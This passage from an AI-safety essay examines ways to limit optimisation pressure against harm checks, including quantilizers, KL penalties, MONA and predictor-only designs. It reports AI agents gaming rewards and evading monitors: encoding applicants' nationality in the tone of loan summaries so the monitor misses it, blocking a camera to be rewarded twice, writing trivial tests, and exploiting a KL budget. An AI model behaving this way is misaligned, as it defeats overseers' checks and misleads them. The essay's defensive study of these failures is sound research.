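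A stronger, theoretical version of the definition would cover the wells. It requires a single overseer to be better informed than every computation up to a certain size, whether or not anyone has run it. The groundwater calculation is one of the smallest of these, so the overseer would have to take it into account. Christiano's candidates for this version, such as a human-judged debate in which both debaters always find the best argument, assume perfect optimization. In the practical version, the overseer can inspect one particular computation and has to match only that one. He thinks none of his practical proposals would plausibly be universal without further ideas.

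The definition also depends on whose expectations E represents. In the comments on the post, Christiano considers an assurance that holds only from the viewpoint of someone who knows little chemistry. He accepts that such an AI system might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but says people should still be fairly happy with the assurance. The pond is a small example of such a disaster. His view is reasonable if these cases are rare, but a search that rewards overlooked savings could make them common.

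### Whether the demands cost too much

The pond example gives little support to the objection that these demands would block useful plans, or cost so much that companies would choose systems without them. If the pond sits over clay, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show that the unlined design is safe. If it sits over sand, the factory has to spend $90,000 on a liner, but it needs that liner. A competitor that skips the check would save the money, but it would poison a neighbor's water.

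The objection is stronger when no practical calculation can settle the question. Suppose a new catalyst would save $300,000, and similar untested catalysts have a 3% chance of doing $4 million of damage. A rule that requires an answer blocks the catalyst. Charging the plan for the expected damage, $120,000, still leaves it with a $180,000 advantage. So charging suits questions that nobody can answer yet, if the rates are roughly right and the possible damage is limited. A strict rule makes more sense when the damage would be irreversible or nobody has a credible estimate of the rate.

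Blocking many safe plans does not necessarily cost much. If a demand rejects nine out of ten of the 900 safe schemes at random and the scores are normally distributed, the best remaining scheme scores on average about three-quarters of a standard deviation below the best of all 900. If the schemes' costs have a standard deviation of $50,000, that is roughly $37,000. The loss is larger if the demand mostly rejects the best plans. Anomaly detection might do this, because a plan that saves a lot of money often does something new.

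Operators may also try to recover the lost savings by drafting more plans. If a demand raises coverage from 90% to 99% but rejects nine-tenths of the safe plans, they need ten times as many drafts to get the same number of safe plans. In the extreme case where harmful plans always score highest, the extra drafts cancel the whole benefit of the better coverage.

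## Limiting selection pressure and keeping the check out of training

Operators have two remedies that don't require anyone to think of the wells. They could leave the check as it is and limit how strongly the search favors high scores. They could also keep the check's results out of training, so that no reward depends on what the predictor works out.

### Choosing at random from the cheapest tenth

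A quantilizer starts from a distribution of options that people trust, ranks the options by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them.

At the factory, the trusted distribution could be the 910 schemes that pass the check, of which 10 are harmful. With q = 0.1, the planner picks at random from the 91 cheapest. Even if all 10 harmful schemes are among them, the chance of picking one is 10/91, or 11%. With q = 0.01, the planner picks from about nine schemes, and all nine could be harmful, so this gives no useful bound on the chance of harm.

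In general, let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Dropping everything outside the top share multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Adding this up over all harmful plans shows that the harm rate can grow by at most a factor of 1/q. The same limit applies to expected damage.

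The bound does not depend on how many plans the planner drafts. If every harmful plan outscores every safe one, taking the best of 100,000 drafts that pass the check almost guarantees harm, while a 0.1-quantilizer still does harm about 11% of the time. A better check also allows stronger selection. With 99% coverage instead of 90%, only 0.11% of the passing plans are harmful, so the bound is 1.1% for q = 0.1 and 11% for q = 0.01.

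Picking at random from the cheapest tenth of schemes usually gives a worse score than taking the cheapest. If the costs of 910 schemes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $50,000, the random pick costs about $73,000 more on average.

The guarantee requires a limit on how much the things left out of the score could count in a plan's favor (Carey 2019, *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*). Missed harms meet this condition because they only count against a plan. If the average passing scheme does $11,000 of missed damage, as in the earlier example, a scheme chosen by a 0.1-quantilizer does at most $110,000 of it on average. If the things left out could be good or bad without limit, only copying the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

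In Carey's experiments on three simple control tasks and games, quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that maximized a flawed score. But copying the human demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the three, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory's guarantee applied.

MIRI's announcement also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factors can multiply when a system quantilizes one choice after another. Suppose a harm requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a 5% chance under the trusted distribution. The whole sequence then has a 1 in 8,000 chance. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes each choice ten times as likely, the chance rises to 1 in 8.

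The bound's usefulness also depends on the distribution the quantilizer starts from. If one engineer in 200 would propose the unlined pond, a 0.1-quantilizer trained on engineers' proposals picks it at most 5% of the time. If half of them would propose it, the bound gives no protection. The bound is more useful for plans that people very rarely propose. If one proposal in a million involves building a smarter successor AI, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in 100,000.

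### Checking only the winner

Operators can also reduce selection by changing when they use the check. So far they have used it as a filter, replacing each rejected plan with the next best. They could instead search without the check, apply it once to the winning plan, and abandon the project if the check rejects that plan.

In the extreme case where harmful plans always score highest, the best of 100 drafts is almost certainly harmful. With 90% coverage, a harmful plan goes ahead 10% of the time under the single check and 63% of the time when the check acts as a filter. With 1,000 drafts, the figures are 10% and over 99.9%.

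This works because the operators accept having no plan in the other 90% of cases. If harm is unrelated to score, they abandon only 9% of searches. But they can't simply search again after a plan fails the check. If each new search also produces a harmful winner, three attempts raise the risk to 27%, and searching until a plan passes makes harm certain.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models often limit selection by training the model for reward while subtracting a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy π and a trusted policy β is

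KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / β(a)).

For each action, the logarithm measures how much more likely the new policy makes it, and the sum averages this over the actions the new policy takes. The sum is measured in nats. Raising one action's probability from 1% to 50%, and lowering the others in proportion, makes the sum about 1.6 nats. If the new policy ever takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, the sum is infinite, so any finite limit rules that action out.

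A 0.1-quantilizer makes every plan in the top tenth ten times as likely, which comes to 2.3 nats. But a budget of 2.3 nats guarantees less than the quantilizer does, because it limits only the average increase, not the increase for each plan. If 1.1% of the trusted policy's plans are harmful, a policy within that budget could do harm 65% of the time, and a policy with a budget of 4.5 nats could do harm every time.

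*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a theoretical result in which training with a KL penalty amounts to a Bayesian update of the original model on the reward. It also cites experiments that compared the penalty with stopping training early. For the same KL divergence, the penalty produced more measured reward but no more true reward.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty has a deeper problem when developers have only a model of the trusted policy. Suppose the factory's engineers would never drain the tank into the river, but a model trained to imitate them gives this a 0.5% chance because its training data was too limited to rule it out. An agent that drains the tank 0.5% of the time matches the model, so its penalty is zero, even though its divergence from the engineers themselves is infinite.

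Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, with more weight on hypotheses that have shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and then predicts that people will act to earn nearly the maximum reward. The variant needs extra code to describe the event, the reward, and a search for a policy that earns a chosen amount of reward. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the variant starts with at least about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight.

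Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the two hypotheses, so the imitator must keep assigning a probability of at least about one in a million to the reward-seeking behavior. An agent can wait for the event and then switch to that behavior for a single penalty of about 20 bits (14 nats), no matter how long it continues. This holds even if the trusted people would never act that way.

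More training data helps very little. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

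Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to play a student in a conversation. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The trusted policy was Mixtral's prediction of what a teacher would write. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget to establish the silence at the start, and continuing it used very little more. With 10 nats, the agent established the silence only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

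A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something the imitator would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the imitator that models them. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, because the agent could stay silent for longer with little added divergence. Developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

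The evidence is limited because no real system performs the ideal Bayesian reasoning in the theorem, and the experiment did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. The experiment shows that an agent can use a modest budget to turn an imitator toward simple, unhelpful behavior, but that behavior was silence, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

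Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people. It uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent at least as close to the trusted people. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody yet has a practical way to build it. It also can't rule out the pond if the trusted engineers sometimes dig unlined ones.

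### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later. An agent can therefore learn to remove the leak detectors because removing the liner afterward then earns reward. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later on, without seeing what it leads to.

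Under this method, removing the detectors still gets credit for the $25,000 it saves, but not for the $90,000 saved later by leaving out the liner. An overseer who knows what detectors are for can outweigh the $25,000 by disapproving, without having to work out where the solvent would go.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, and code that passed them but failed a better set of held-out tests. The code produced with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

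In the second setting, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided the case from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to put the information into the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never caught this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application no longer affected its performance.

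The loan experiment resembles training against a harm check, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it recorded a box going in. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, which earned the reward twice. An agent that optimized one step at a time did not learn to do this.

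The method stops working if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen model finished the loan task, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that this model would use nationality. They warn that a powerful forecaster could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve the step without understanding why. At the factory, an overseer who approves whichever plan the predictor forecasts to be cheapest would approve the unlined pond.

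MONA also can't prevent harms that take only one step. If the planner submits a complete design for an unlined pond, the outcome depends on whether the overseer approves it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate and too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in one. They also point out that the method only removes an incentive for multi-step schemes, so a model could still pursue one for some other reason.

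The drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. *MONA* gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so a human overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring would be enough for those. Grid agents that optimized over more steps also tended to perform better, up to the point where they began blocking the camera.

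### Averaging over futures that look equally good

A search can also select results that exploit the people who judge them. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant paperclip marketer and, five years later, sincerely concludes that making paperclips is the best use of their life. Nothing along the way looks wrong, so an honest reporter would have nothing to flag.

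They suggest using the fact that such an outcome is rare unless somebody selects for it. The viewer could have watched many other advertisements and had no strong preference among them beforehand. In almost all of those futures, the viewer still thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad. An AI system that averages over futures that look equally good to the viewer would give the one odd conclusion very little weight, even if nobody understands how the advertisement works.

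The factory's planner might similarly draft 1,000 versions of a presentation and show the managers the one that persuades them groundwater doesn't matter. If they would still care about it after seeing any of the other 999, averaging what they conclude across all the versions gives the odd conclusion a weight of 0.1%. This protects the standard people use to judge the pond, but it doesn't reveal where the solvent goes, because the managers wouldn't learn that from any of the presentations.

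The averaging requires the AI system to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. This is fairly easy when the system itself compared the alternatives, since it has already forecast their results. It is much harder when a rival company or a later AI system selected the plan, because the predictor may have no forecast of the options the selector rejected. Christiano and colleagues say this could remain an open problem even if someone solves ELK.

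An average can also be wrong when the unusual case is the healthy one. People can breathe only a narrow range of atmospheres. If most other atmospheres would slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms, averaging over all atmospheres would favor the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions similar to the ones people have adapted to, rather than to whatever happens by default, which someone else may have manipulated.

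### A predictor trained only to predict

Selecting among plans doesn't change the predictor, but training it on a reward that depends on the harms it computes can lower its coverage. Developers can avoid this by never training the predictor on the effects of its answers. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares such a predictor to the laws of physics, which don't favor any outcome. He founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea.

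His proposal rules out two-way interaction between the predictor and the world during training, and bars developers from training it to reduce its errors after deployment. Otherwise the predictor could learn to make biased forecasts that influence people, for example by persuading engineers to give it more computing power.

The predictor answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and Bengio claims that with enough data and computing power its confident answers can be trusted. Since future harm is uncertain, people would ask, for example, whether the chance of harm is below 1%, and block the plan unless the predictor confidently answers "true". He acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve ELK, because the predictor might answer "unknown" about something it knows.

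For the pond, "unknown" would be a useful answer. A predictor that hasn't worked out where the solvent goes should not assign a high probability to nobody getting hurt, so the operators would reject the plan. But this requires the predictor's uncertainty to be accurate on a question it never needed to answer for its forecasts. Bengio's guarantee applies in the limit of growing data and computing power, and a real predictor could wrongly assign a high probability to the pond being safe.

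Developers can apply the same separation to a reasoning model by giving the grader that sets its reward only the final plan and not the chain of thought. A plan that leaves out the liner then earns the same reward whether or not the chain of thought covers where the solvent goes, so the reward neither discourages nor encourages covering it. But if the final plan must list every foreseen harm and the grader deducts points for each, the reward again penalizes foreseeing harm.

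Developers can also bring the check back into training by using its results to choose between models. Suppose 10% of the plans from each of two models are harmful. The check catches 95% of the first model's harmful plans and 80% of the second's, so it rejects 9.5% of the first model's plans and 8% of the second's. Developers who keep the model with fewer rejections will pick the second, which gets four times as many harmful plans past the check. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics.

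### Searching against a check that training never touched

Keeping the check out of training preserves coverage but doesn't fill existing gaps. The factory's planner found the unlined pond even though the predictor never changed.

The planner needs the same separation, since a reward for passing the check can teach it to propose plans that are hard to analyze. Bengio says developers will have to design agents that don't exploit weaknesses in the predictor that guards them. He says he has plans for this but doesn't describe them in the talk. Taking the check out of the planner's reward removes the incentive to complicate plans, but a search for low costs can still find the pond because it is cheap.

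Keeping the check out of training works better when selection is also limited. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the risk below 11% only while coverage stays at 90%. If training lowers coverage to 50%, then 5.3% of the plans that pass are harmful, and the same quantilizer guarantees only a risk below 53%.
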